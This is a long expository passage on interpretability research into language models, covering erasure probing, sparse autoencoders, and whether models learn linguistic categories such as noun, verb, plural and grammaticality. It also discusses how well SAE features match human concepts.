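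Erasing part of speech reduced accuracy far more for some words than for others. With the word hidden, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, and in one sentence BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%, and random erasure alone lowered it to 38.9%. When Elazar and colleagues erased only the distinction between nouns and all other words, overall accuracy fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. BERT seems to rely on part of speech mainly to decide whether a grammatical word such as "and" or a content word belongs in the gap.

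Elazar and colleagues warn that their method removes only what a linear probe can detect, and may also remove other features correlated with the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with two newer, more precise methods. Mean projection erases only the directions along which the classes' average activations differ. Twelve classes have at most 11 such directions, far fewer than the 264 the original method erased. LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents a linear probe from detecting the property. In two of the three cases tested, random erasure did more damage than the original method, which Elazar and colleagues would have counted as no evidence that the network uses the property. This never happened with the newer methods, so some negative results from the original method may be mistaken.

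Changing a property is often more informative than erasing it, because researchers can predict what the new output should be. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changes information about relative clauses and measures the effect on verb agreement. In an earlier experiment it cites, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for agreement to adjust a language model's activations, and the model's predictions improved. This comes close to Harding's test for misrepresentation.

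If an intervention changes the output in the expected way, and changes it more than a comparable random intervention does, the output depends on the information at that point in the network, though other parts of the network may matter too. If the output doesn't change, the network may have a second copy of the information, hold it in a non-linear form, or use it only for outputs that nobody measured.

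### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and erasure need a list of labels, so they can find only what a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without labels. It works in two steps, which Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write as

z = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

The encoder, in the first line, turns the language model's activations x into a longer list z. The function σ, for example a ReLU, sets most entries of z to 0. The decoder, in the second line, tries to rebuild x from the few entries that remain. Each entry has its own direction, a row of W_dec, and x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry, plus a constant. The rows of W_dec are the dictionary. A common choice of loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

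L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(|z1| + |z2| + … + |zm|)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. A second term is needed because a dictionary with more directions than x has dimensions can rebuild x perfectly in endless ways, most of them using many entries at once. The second term penalizes every active entry in proportion to its size, which favors descriptions with few entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers usually also fix the length of each dictionary direction at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the entries tiny and the directions very long. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest entries.

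The penalty on strength has two side effects, which the earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 1. The loss is then (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE minimizes its loss by reporting a strength of 0.9. Suppose instead that features 1 and 2 occur together, giving activations (0.5, 0.87). Two dictionary entries of strength 1 rebuild these activations exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single entry pointing along (0.5, 0.87) also rebuilds them exactly, with a penalty of only λ. If the two features often occur together, training may therefore create an entry for the pair, even if the language model reads them separately.

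So an SAE finds a compact description of the activations, but that description may not follow the steps of the network's own computation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They also point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for the property it stands for. An SAE supplies only the direction, and a person or another language model usually guesses the property from the texts that activate the entry most strongly.

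Liu and Deng object that such descriptions are correlational, because they cover when an entry is active but not what it does. To test an entry's effect, they set it to 0, which subtracts its contribution from the model's activations, and let the model finish running. They chose entries whose directions favour a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". Removing one changed the score of the token its direction favours most by a median of between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer. For comparison entries that made equally large contributions at the same position, the median was between 0.02 and 0.13. The chosen entries therefore affect the output, though an effect on a token that the direction already favours is not very surprising. In the two Gemma models they studied, only about a quarter of the entries passed their test for favouring a coherent group of tokens.

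An entry that is active on nouns and little else is therefore the same kind of evidence as a successful probe, with the advantage that the SAE was trained without noun labels. Showing that the model uses the direction requires an intervention. The absence of a noun entry is only weak evidence that the activations lack this information, because the dictionary may be too small, may have divided nouns among many entries, or may have left the information in the part of x that x̂ fails to reconstruct. If a linear probe on the same activations can pick out the nouns, the information is there and the SAE has missed it or split it up.

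## Do language models learn noun and verb?

A researcher who looks for nouns in a network, with or without labeled data, must first decide which words are nouns. In annotated collections of text, every word is labeled with a part of speech, but the usual definitions of noun and verb conflict on some common words.

### Defining the two classes

School grammars define nouns and verbs by meaning. A noun names a person, place or thing, and a verb names an action or event. This works for "child" and "arrive", but not for "destruction", a noun that names an event. Linguists therefore rely more on distribution, the positions where a word can occur. A noun can follow "the", and a verb can follow "will". They also use inflection, the changes in a word's form. Nouns typically have plurals, and verbs have past tenses.

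| Word | What it names | Can follow "the" | Can follow "will" | Has a plural | Has a past tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| child | a person | yes | no | yes | no |
| arrive | an event | no | yes | no | yes |
| destruction | an event | yes | no | hardly ever | no |
| run | an event | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| swimming | an event | yes | no | no | no |

"Run" passes every test for both noun and verb because English has one of each spelled this way, and the context nearly always settles which one a speaker is using. "Swimming" is harder to classify. In "her constant swimming of the Channel", it behaves like a noun, with an adjective before it and "of" after it. In "her constantly swimming the Channel", it takes an adverb and a direct object, as a verb does, yet the whole phrase can be the subject of a sentence, as a noun phrase can. In the early 1970s, the linguist John Robert Ross proposed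 that noun and verb are the ends of a scale, with forms like this one in between.

Linguists also disagree about whether all languages have the two classes. A famous test case is Nuu-chah-nulth, a language of Vancouver Island formerly known as Nootka. Morris Swadesh showed in 1939 that its words for "man" and "work" can exchange places. The sentence means "the man is working" when "man" has the article and "work" has the predicate ending, and "the one working is a man" when the two endings are exchanged. Dale Kinkade argued in 1983 that the neighbouring Salish languages have no distinction between noun and verb. Others have found subtler differences, such as William Jacobsen's 1979 observation that a Nuu-chah-nulth word like "man" can be a subject without the article, whereas a word like "work" can't. So the dispute is partly about how large a difference must be to make two classes.

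William Croft answers by separating what a word means from what a speaker does with it. Words can denote objects, properties or actions, and speakers can use them to refer to something, to describe it or to say something about it. Speakers use a typical noun to refer to an object and a typical verb to say that an action happens. "Destruction" is a less typical noun because speakers use it to refer to an action.

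Some early evidence suggests a similar division in the brain. Huang, Bekemeier and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Encoding of Semantic and Grammatical Dimensions of Parts of Speech*, record the brain's magnetic fields while people listen to stories in Chinese, English or Basque. They code each content word for its type of meaning and its function. "Sleep", for example, denotes an action in both "she is sleeping" and "a sleeping baby", but has a different function in each. In preliminary results, both codes helped to predict the recordings even after controls for each word's frequency and predictability. Meaning tended to matter in temporal regions, and function in frontal and parietal ones. But the regions varied between languages, and the results come from only 24 Chinese, 15 English and 12 Basque listeners, out of 66 planned for each language.

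### A network with 29 words

Jeffrey Elman showed in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990) that a network can separate nouns from verbs using only the order of words. His network received one word at a time and was trained to predict the next. At each step, it also received a copy of its hidden activations from the step before, so earlier words could influence the prediction.

The vocabulary had 18 nouns, such as "woman", "dragon" and "sandwich", and 11 verbs, such as "eat", "chase" and "sleep". A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from templates such as "human, verb of eating, food", which yields "woman eat sandwich". Elman joined the sentences into one stream of about 27,000 words, without marking where each ended. As in Hinton's family-tree network, each word had its own input unit, so all words started out equally similar to one another.

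Nobody could predict this stream exactly, because several foods can follow "woman eat". The best a network can do is give each possible word its correct probability, and Elman's came close. He then averaged the hidden activations for each word over all its occurrences and grouped the 29 averages by similarity. The verbs formed one large group and the nouns another. Within the nouns, animate things were separate from inanimate ones, humans from animals, and food from things that break. The verbs divided by whether they take an object.

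Elman also replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", whose input unit had never been active in training. The average activations for "zog" were related to those for the other words in much the same way as the activations for "man" had been. The network had never learned anything about "zog", so the word's place in the map must have come from the words around it in the text.

The network recovered classes that Elman had built into his templates, which is a weaker result than discovering them in English. His vocabulary also avoided the problem of "run", because words such as "smell" and "break" occurred only as verbs. In real text, averaging over a word's occurrences would mislead. Suppose "child" occurs ten times after "the" and never after "will", "arrive" ten times after "will" and never after "the", and "run" four times after "the" and eight times after "will". The cosine of the angle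 between two lists of counts, a common measure of similarity, is 0.89 for "run" and "arrive" and 0.45 for "run" and "child", so "run" would join the verbs but lie partway toward the nouns. But each of its 12 occurrences is plainly a noun or a verb. This gradation comes from the averaging, whereas "swimming" can be in between in a single occurrence. A model of real English therefore has to work out a word's category each time it occurs.

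### Whole classes before single words

The order in which a model learns things is some evidence of whether it learns categories or individual words. In *Language Models Learn POS First*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) followed language models through training and found that the models learned part of speech early but kept learning about a text's topic throughout.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, asked a finer question, which comes from a dispute about children. On one account, children learn general properties of classes early and use them to learn new words. On the other, they memorise how they have heard each word used and generalise later. Jian and Manning examined 450 saved versions of GPT-2 small from a training run of 400,000 steps. They compared two pairs of verb classes:

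- 35 verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", with 36 verbs of motion, such as "go" and "flee". Both take "to".
- 16 reciprocal verbs, such as "speak" and "meet", with 16 verbs like "spray" and "load". Both take "with".

The model received the beginnings of natural sentences, up to a phrase such as "goes to the", and predicted the next word. Someone who gives gives to a recipient, and someone who goes goes to a place, so a trained model should expect words like "family" after one kind of verb and "airport" after the other. For each verb, Jian and Manning averaged the predicted probabilities over all its sentences. They then measured how far two verbs' predictions, P and Q, differ by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

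D(P, Q) = ½·Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/M(x)) + ½·Σ Q(x)·log(Q(x)/M(x))

Here M is the average of P and Q, and the sums run over all possible next words x. If "family" and "airport" were the only possibilities, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after one verb and 0.2 and 0.8 after the other, M would be 0.5 for each word. With logarithms to base 2, D would be 0.28. D is 0 when the predictions are identical, and with this base it can't exceed 1.

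Giving verbs diverged from motion verbs 50 training steps before verbs within either class began to differ from each other. If the model had memorised verbs one by one, the differences within a class should have appeared first. For the other pair of classes, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. The difference between classes peaked by step 3,000 for the first pair and by step 1,000 for the second, while verbs in the same class kept growing apart until the end of training.

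The 50-step lead probably matters less than it seems to, because the test for classes ranks many comparisons at once and can detect a small but consistent difference before it shows in an average. Jian and Manning's control is better evidence. They built a simple exemplar learner that only counts the words found near each verb, and gave it growing amounts of the same training text. In this learner, verbs of giving first diverged from one another and only later came together as a class, while in GPT-2 they never went through that early divergence.

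Within the first 100 steps, the model also separated verbs that need an object, such as "astound", from those that don't, such as "fall". It began to handle relative clauses much later, around step 950 for reciprocal verbs and 1,900 for verbs of giving. The order was the same in three training runs, though Jian and Manning acknowledge that it could reflect how often each construction occurs.

The experiment tested one small model on divisions among verbs, not on the difference between nouns and verbs. It measured predictions, so it doesn't show what changed inside the network. It does count against the suggestion that language models succeed because they have enough parameters to store examples. The result doesn't support innate grammar. Some theories in which children start from abstractions assume that linguistic categories are inborn, but GPT-2 had none before training.

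### Plural and past tense across languages

Inflection helps distinguish nouns from verbs, and it is easier to test than the classes themselves because "plural" and "past tense" are more uniform categories than "noun". In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) trained probes on 25 models, from BERT Base to Qwen2.5-7B, in six languages. They trained one kind of probe to identify a word regardless of its form, so "walk" and "walked" counted as the same, and another to identify the inflection.

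A linear probe identified English words with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, but accuracy fell with depth in every family of models. Inflection stayed readable in all layers. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probes scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher on inflection than on control tasks with random labels, across models and languages. Deeper layers thus preserve a word's inflection better than its identity. That makes sense for a model that predicts what comes next, because many different plural nouns take the same verb form.

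Most errors occurred with rare words and rare inflections. This fits statistical clusters better than a rule that applies equally to every plural, although the probe may also have learned rare categories less well because it had fewer examples of them. Li and Subramani's steering experiments give another reason for caution. Some models compress their activations into few dimensions in the middle layers, and changing the activations there had less effect on the output, even though probes could still identify the inflection.

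In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models use the same features for different languages. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of two 8-billion-parameter models: Llama 3, trained mainly on English, and Aya 23, designed for 23 languages. They also trained a probe for each grammatical concept in each language, such as gender in French, then identified the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced each probe.

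Different languages shared up to half of these features for the same concept. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Erasing every feature shared by at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy on Llama 3 to 61%, and erasing only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64%. Different concepts shared only about 14% of their features on average. Masculine and singular shared 41%, probably because one ending often expresses both.

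These figures only measure effects on probes, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed the features while a model was translating, and could alter the number, tense or gender of the words it wrote. This is better evidence that the features are part of the model's own processing. It doesn't settle the linguists' dispute about universal categories, because the labels came from a scheme that already applies the same terms to every language, and the 23 languages don't include Nuu-chah-nulth or any of the Salish languages.

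*LinguaLens* (2025) covers a wider range of phenomena in English and Chinese, from word formation to pragmatics. It pairs sentences that have a linguistic property with close variants that lack it, and looks for autoencoder features that distinguish the two. Such pairs help separate a sentence's grammatical properties from its topic, because the topic hardly changes within a pair.

### Which plural features affect the verb

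A feature that marks plural nouns might have nothing to do with grammar and exist because people discuss groups in different terms from individuals. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, tested which features matter for choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They worked mostly on Pythia-70m, a six-layer model.

They used pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number, such as "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees". To measure how strongly the model prefers singular verbs, they compared the probabilities of singular and plural forms for 367 verbs. A single pair such as "has" and "have" could mislead, because it also plays a part in forming tenses. Then they took one feature of the plural noun and gave it the value that it has in the singular sentence. The strength of the feature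 is the share of the difference between the two sentences that this change produces:

strength = (score after the change − score of the plural sentence) / (score of the singular sentence − score of the plural sentence)

For example, if the preference for singular verbs is 2 in the singular sentence, −1 in the plural sentence and 0.5 after the change, the strength is 1.5/3, or 0.5. The opposite change, from singular to plural, has its own strength value.

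The table gives the results for sentences with a relative clause, like the two above. It covers only features of the embeddings, which don't yet reflect any context.

| Model | Features with a strength of at least about 0.2 | Strongest feature listed first: plural to singular | Same feature: singular to plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 8 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

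All the features in the table mark plural nouns. In a different type of sentence, Llama had one that marks singular nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models treat singular as the default and mark only the plural. English nouns work the same way, with an ending added to "dog" to make "dogs". The conclusion is plausible, but it depends partly on the tool, and they did find some features for singular nouns in Pythia with their longest test sentences. Llama also reverses the difference between the two directions, since turning a singular into a plural worked better than turning a plural into a singular.

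Pythia's plural features depend on meaning as well as grammar. One responds most strongly to words for people ("men", "children"), another to words for objects ("lamps", "trucks") and another to words connected with art, religion and communication ("poems", "monks"). The larger models had fewer relevant features, with one dominant in each, even though their autoencoders had larger dictionaries. Perhaps larger models learn a more general plural feature, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

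Pythia also has features that mark plural nouns but don't affect the verb. Experiments on features can mislead in another way. When Solinsky and Pakhomov set a feature in the fifth layer to a high value by hand, it strongly promoted plural verbs. In normal use, however, it followed the number of the noun inside the relative clause ("dog" in the example), so the model wasn't using it to choose the verb for "the man". An intervention can show that a feature is able to change the output, but checking whether it normally does so requires looking at its values when nobody interferes.

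### Using a category, representing it and naming it

Hardly any native speaker would say "the destroy was terrible", but many would struggle to define "noun" in a way that includes "destruction". They use the category correctly, and something in their brains presumably keeps track of it, but they can't explain it. Similarly, a language model may use a category correctly in its output, have a variable for it in its activations, and be able to label words and explain the grammar, but none of these guarantees the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book would produce correct sentences without any variable for nouns. Elman's network had a variable but couldn't name it, because "noun" wasn't among its 29 words. A dictionary program can label words without being able to form a sentence.

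Current chatbots readily label words as nouns or verbs and give textbook definitions of the terms. But their training text includes textbooks, so a correct definition may show only that they learned what people say about nouns. A model that fails to answer correctly may still have learned the difference between nouns and verbs. In 2023, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy observed that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical can underestimate its abilities, and smaller models may not be able to answer questions at all.

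The usual alternative is to compare the probabilities that a model gives to sentences, but an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, yet people often make this mistake, so the sentence is probably more likely to occur than many long, unusual sentences that are correct. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, therefore looked for a variable inside the models that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Such a variable would have to reflect word classes to some extent, since putting a verb where a noun belongs can make a sentence ungrammatical.

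The researchers took 50,000 sentences from news and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the activations at the last token. Then they tested it on sentences written for linguistic research, whose errors are much subtler. They measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, where guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, with the probe trained only on English.

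| Test language | Score from sentence probability | Score from probe |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Probability did better when the two sentences were nearly identical, picking the grammatical English sentence 75% of the time, compared with 88% for the probe. In Dutch it was slightly ahead of the probe. It was also better than the probe at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the award" from "The actor won the battle". So the probe wasn't just another measure of how likely a sentence is. On the English test, its scores correlated only weakly with the probabilities, at 0.23.

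Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, got similar results with an even simpler probe, the average activations for grammatical sentences minus the average for ungrammatical ones. They used it on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. As one control, they probed the word just before an error, such as "dogs" in "These dogs likes to jump", where nothing is wrong yet. There, the probes did about as well as probes trained on shuffled labels. Probes trained on one kind of grammatical error also worked on many others, and to some degree in other languages.

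Roni Katzir has argued that language models do not distinguish what is grammatical from what is likely. The probes are good evidence that the activations contain this distinction, but neither study changed the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the models' own sentences got worse. A direction for grammaticality could also combine many separate signals of error without containing a general category such as noun.

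### The linguist's categories or graded clusters?

On one reading of these results, language models have independently learned categories that linguists already had. Elman's network separated nouns from verbs, GPT-2 learned verbs class by class, and much larger models use the same features for number and gender in different languages. On another reading, the models have only statistical clusters, and linguists name the ones they recognise. Grouping by similarity produces a tree for any set of vectors, and people decide where to divide it into groups and what to call them.

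Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested whether linguists' groupings of grammatical phenomena match the internal organisation of seven models. They used 67 phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect sentence. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units whose activations differed most between the correct and incorrect sentences. The units selected from two halves of the data overlapped by 63% to 95%. Setting the selected units to 0 reduced accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop was 20.9 points for Gemma but only 0.8 for DeepSeek.

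Linguists had already sorted the 67 phenomena into 12 groups. If the models used the same groups, phenomena within a group should share more units with each other than with phenomena in other groups.

| Group | Overlap within the group | Overlap with other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of determiner and noun ("these dogs") | 68.9% | 10.1% |
| Agreement of subject and verb ("dogs bark") | 40.3% | 9.5% |
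| Agreement of pronoun and antecedent ("the cats licked themselves") | 23.1% | 7.8% |
| Quantifiers | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Irregular forms | 4.3% | 5.7% |

Agreement therefore seems to be a real category for these models, while the linguists' groups for quantifiers and irregular forms don't. This counts against the simple form of both readings, because all the groups should be real categories if the models had just rediscovered the textbook, and none should be if the names were arbitrary. The result for irregular forms is what we would expect if each is an exception to be learned separately, so a mismatch with the linguists' grouping isn't necessarily a failure to learn grammar.

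A grammatical category also has to extend to new words. An English speaker who hears "I saw a zog" can immediately say "two zogs" and "the zog's tail". A cluster that only summarised past uses wouldn't allow this, because a new word has none. Elman's "zog" experiment was a first, very small test. Jian and Manning cite a later one by Kanishka Misra and Najoung Kim, who studied how BERT handles invented words and settled on a position between the two accounts, "abstractions encoded by exemplars".

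The evidence that language models learn noun and verb is thinner than the evidence that they learn number and agreement. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT's predictions got much worse when they erased part of speech, but only slightly worse when they erased just the distinction between nouns and other words. Perhaps other information made up for the loss, or perhaps BERT depends more on narrower properties, such as being plural or being able to follow "the", that usually occur together in nouns.

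If so, language models may have no single variable for "noun" and still have learned the category under the distributional definition, which requires only that a word can take certain positions. Croft's analysis and Ross's scale suggest that people's noun category may also be a set of properties that usually occur together but sometimes don't, as in "swimming". A model that represented these properties separately would lack a convenient label, but not necessarily any knowledge of English.

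## Do learned features match human concepts?

Language models appear to have features for plurals and grammatical agreement, but perhaps none for the concept of a noun. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers can look for thousands of concepts at once. They usually call each entry in an SAE's dictionary a feature, although the model itself may not use it.

### What a match would be

In the ideal case, one feature corresponds to one concept. The feature is active on every instance of the concept and on nothing else, and changing it changes the model's output as anyone who has the concept would expect. Precision is the share of the feature's active cases that are instances of the concept. Recall is the share of instances on which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them:

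F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a text of 1,000 words contains 100 plural nouns, and we compare four invented features with the concept "plural noun".

| Feature | Active on | Plural nouns among these | Precision | Recall | F1 | Removing it affects the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 words | 20 | 100% | 20% | 0.33 | slightly |
| B | 300 words | 100 | 33% | 100% | 0.50 | slightly |
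| C | 100 words | 95 | 95% | 95% | 0.95 | no |
| D | 80 words | 60 | 75% | 60% | 0.67 | yes |

Four hypothetical features could each match the concept "plural noun" to a different extent. Feature A might respond only to plural names of animals, but anyone who saw only the words that activate it would think "plural noun" described it perfectly. Feature B might respond to all nouns. Feature C might fit the concept almost perfectly even though the model doesn't use it to choose the verb, and instead uses feature D, which fits less well.

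Attempts to measure such matches predate SAEs. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which compared the parts of an image that activate a unit in a vision network with the parts that people had labelled, for example as lamp or sky. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues published TCAV, which started from a concept rather than a unit. It used examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, to find a direction in the activations, and then measured how often a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".

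In the first large studies using sparse auto-encoders (SAEs), researchers extracted features first and named them afterwards. Grindrod (2026) recounts in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that Bricken and colleagues extracted 4,096 features from a one-layer model in 2023, and that Templeton and colleagues extracted up to 34 million from a version of Claude a year later. Many of these features seemed to stand for recognisable things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

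When a feature doesn't match a human concept, the cause may be the SAE or the model. Researchers can try to tell which by training another dictionary on the same activations. Any differences between the dictionaries come from how they were built, since the model is the same. A failure that appears in every dictionary is more likely to come from the model, unless all the dictionaries share a flaw.

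### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often has several narrow features in place of a smaller one's single broad feature, which researchers call splitting. A larger dictionary can also merge concepts. In an example that Grindrod takes from earlier work, a small dictionary has the five features "circle", "square", "red", "blue" and "green", and a larger one has six, one for each combination of color and shape. A text about a blue square then activates one feature instead of two, which SAE training rewards, but the larger dictionary no longer has a separate feature for blue.

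Absorption stops a general feature from activating on some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a model marks women's names along the direction (1, 0) and the name "Lily" along (0, 1), so the activations for "Lily" are (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features at strength 1, and incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If its "Lily" feature points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, that feature alone can reconstruct (1, 1) at strength 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a women's-name feature that doesn't activate on "Lily", which lowers the feature's recall even though the model still marks "Lily" as a woman's name.

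*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of tokens as concepts. In one sparse autoencoder (SAE), the feature for "s" missed 682 tokens that begin with "s". On 306 of them, a feature for the fragment "st" was active instead. That feature also responded to "estanding", which doesn't begin with "s", so it wasn't just a narrower version of the "s" feature. The SAE keeps only the 40 highest-scoring features for each token. On most of the missed tokens, the "s" feature had a positive score but wasn't in the top 40.

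So the tool causes much of the problem. Matryoshka SAEs, a variant that Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, reduce both absorption and merged features, according to Grindrod. They require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest, which pushes that part towards general features. But these general features still don't look much like basic concepts. In a sample Grindrod drew, the most general group included a feature for errors in a particular way of compiling code, while the most specific group included a feature for the word "the".

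Even without these faults, researchers would have to choose a size for the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask 2025) tested whether some size gives a complete list of indivisible features. Inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one sometimes improved the smaller one, so it had been missing information. A "meta-SAE", trained on the directions in a dictionary instead of on activations, often broke a feature of a large SAE into a combination of features from a smaller one, so those large-SAE features were not indivisible. Leask recommends either looking for another method or choosing whatever size suits the task. Grindrod calls the argument preliminary because it concentrates on two SAEs.

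### Dictionaries that depend on chance

SAE training starts from random weights, and a different random start, or seed, can give a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each feature with one in the other dictionary and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the weights that detect the two features and between the weights that write them. The dictionaries shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B, whose dictionaries were four times as large. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

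The model was identical each time, so these differences come from the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't list the features the model "truly" uses. They also found that an older type of SAE, which penalizes activation strength, was more consistent than the type that keeps a fixed number of features. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) found that, within a single dictionary, SAEs with tightly constrained weights reduce the overlap between features that are active together, while less constrained designs let some of it remain.

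A feature that does not reappear may still reflect something real. One dictionary might have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) and (0.67, −0.33, 0.67). Both span the same three dimensions, but the highest cosine between a direction from one and a direction from the other is 0.67, so they would share no features under Paulo and Belrose's rule.

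Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each and checked how often each feature of one SAE had a close match in the others. On average, a feature had a match about 75% of the time, although this figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. The unstable features together covered much the same region of the activation space each time, but the SAEs divided that region differently.

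Individual unstable features also mattered less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones are active less often, and the predictions still suffered far less. The stable features tended to represent phrases, syntactic roles and groups of related meanings, while the unstable ones tended to represent fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Chance therefore affects the more familiar-looking features less, so the search for human concepts is more promising than the raw overlap suggests.

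### Concepts that lie on curves

Some concepts have an order or a cycle that a single direction can't capture. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced and Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 along Monday's direction, so that value can't distinguish the day after Monday from the day before. The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is near the centre of the circle and doesn't correspond to any day.

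Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curves and surfaces of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B for days, years, ages, temperatures and colours. They call them manifolds, but say the word is "partly hope" because nobody knows whether the shapes meet the strict mathematical definition. When they moved the activations along the shapes, for instance from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This is good evidence that the curves are part of the model and affect what it does, at least for these concepts, which Bhalla and colleagues chose because they vary continuously.

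An SAE could represent such a shape with a few features that span its dimensions and vary in strength along the curve. The five types of SAE that Bhalla and colleagues tested used many more features than the shape has dimensions, and most of these features covered only a short stretch of it. The features for days of the week therefore match individual days fairly well but don't show their order. Most SAEs learned some features for a year's last digit and others for its decade.

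Here the network has a structure that the tool wasn't designed to find. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this mismatch also explains some of the dependence on chance, because short pieces can cover a curve in many equally good ways. It would also explain why steering with one feature often works badly, since pushing in a straight line moves off the curve. To reassemble the pieces, they grouped features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered the shapes for temperature and colour without labels and revealed an unexpected one, for degrees of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. They consider the method a workaround, because many features belong partly to one shape and partly to another.

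### Many features for one concept, many concepts for one feature

Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as the set of its instances and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it, so matching them means comparing two sets. In an SAE that uses ReLU, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. A single feature can therefore match a concept only if a flat boundary can separate the concept's instances from everything else. If other cases surround the concept on all sides, several features are needed, each excluding some of the neighbours. In an artificial example of this kind, the best single feature had an F1 score of 0.41, while requiring seven features to be active together gave a score of 0.89. If the other cases lie in a gap in the middle of the concept, no such combination can exclude them without also excluding part of the concept.

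Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in representations of photographs. The best single feature for tench, a kind of fish, scored 0.45, and a combination of five scored 0.77. This pattern is partly due to the type of SAE. When they tried SAEs that keep only the strongest features, a single feature gave the best score for 12 of their 15 image and text concepts. In such an SAE, a feature's boundary depends partly on how strong the other features are, so one feature can mark out a more complicated region.

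They then examined 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they found the features active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter, then chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. Only 5% of the chosen features closely matched their letter. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to mark something like "b near the start". When Zhang and colleagues went from a concept to its feature, then to the concept that best fits that feature, they got the original concept back in only 0.3% of cases.

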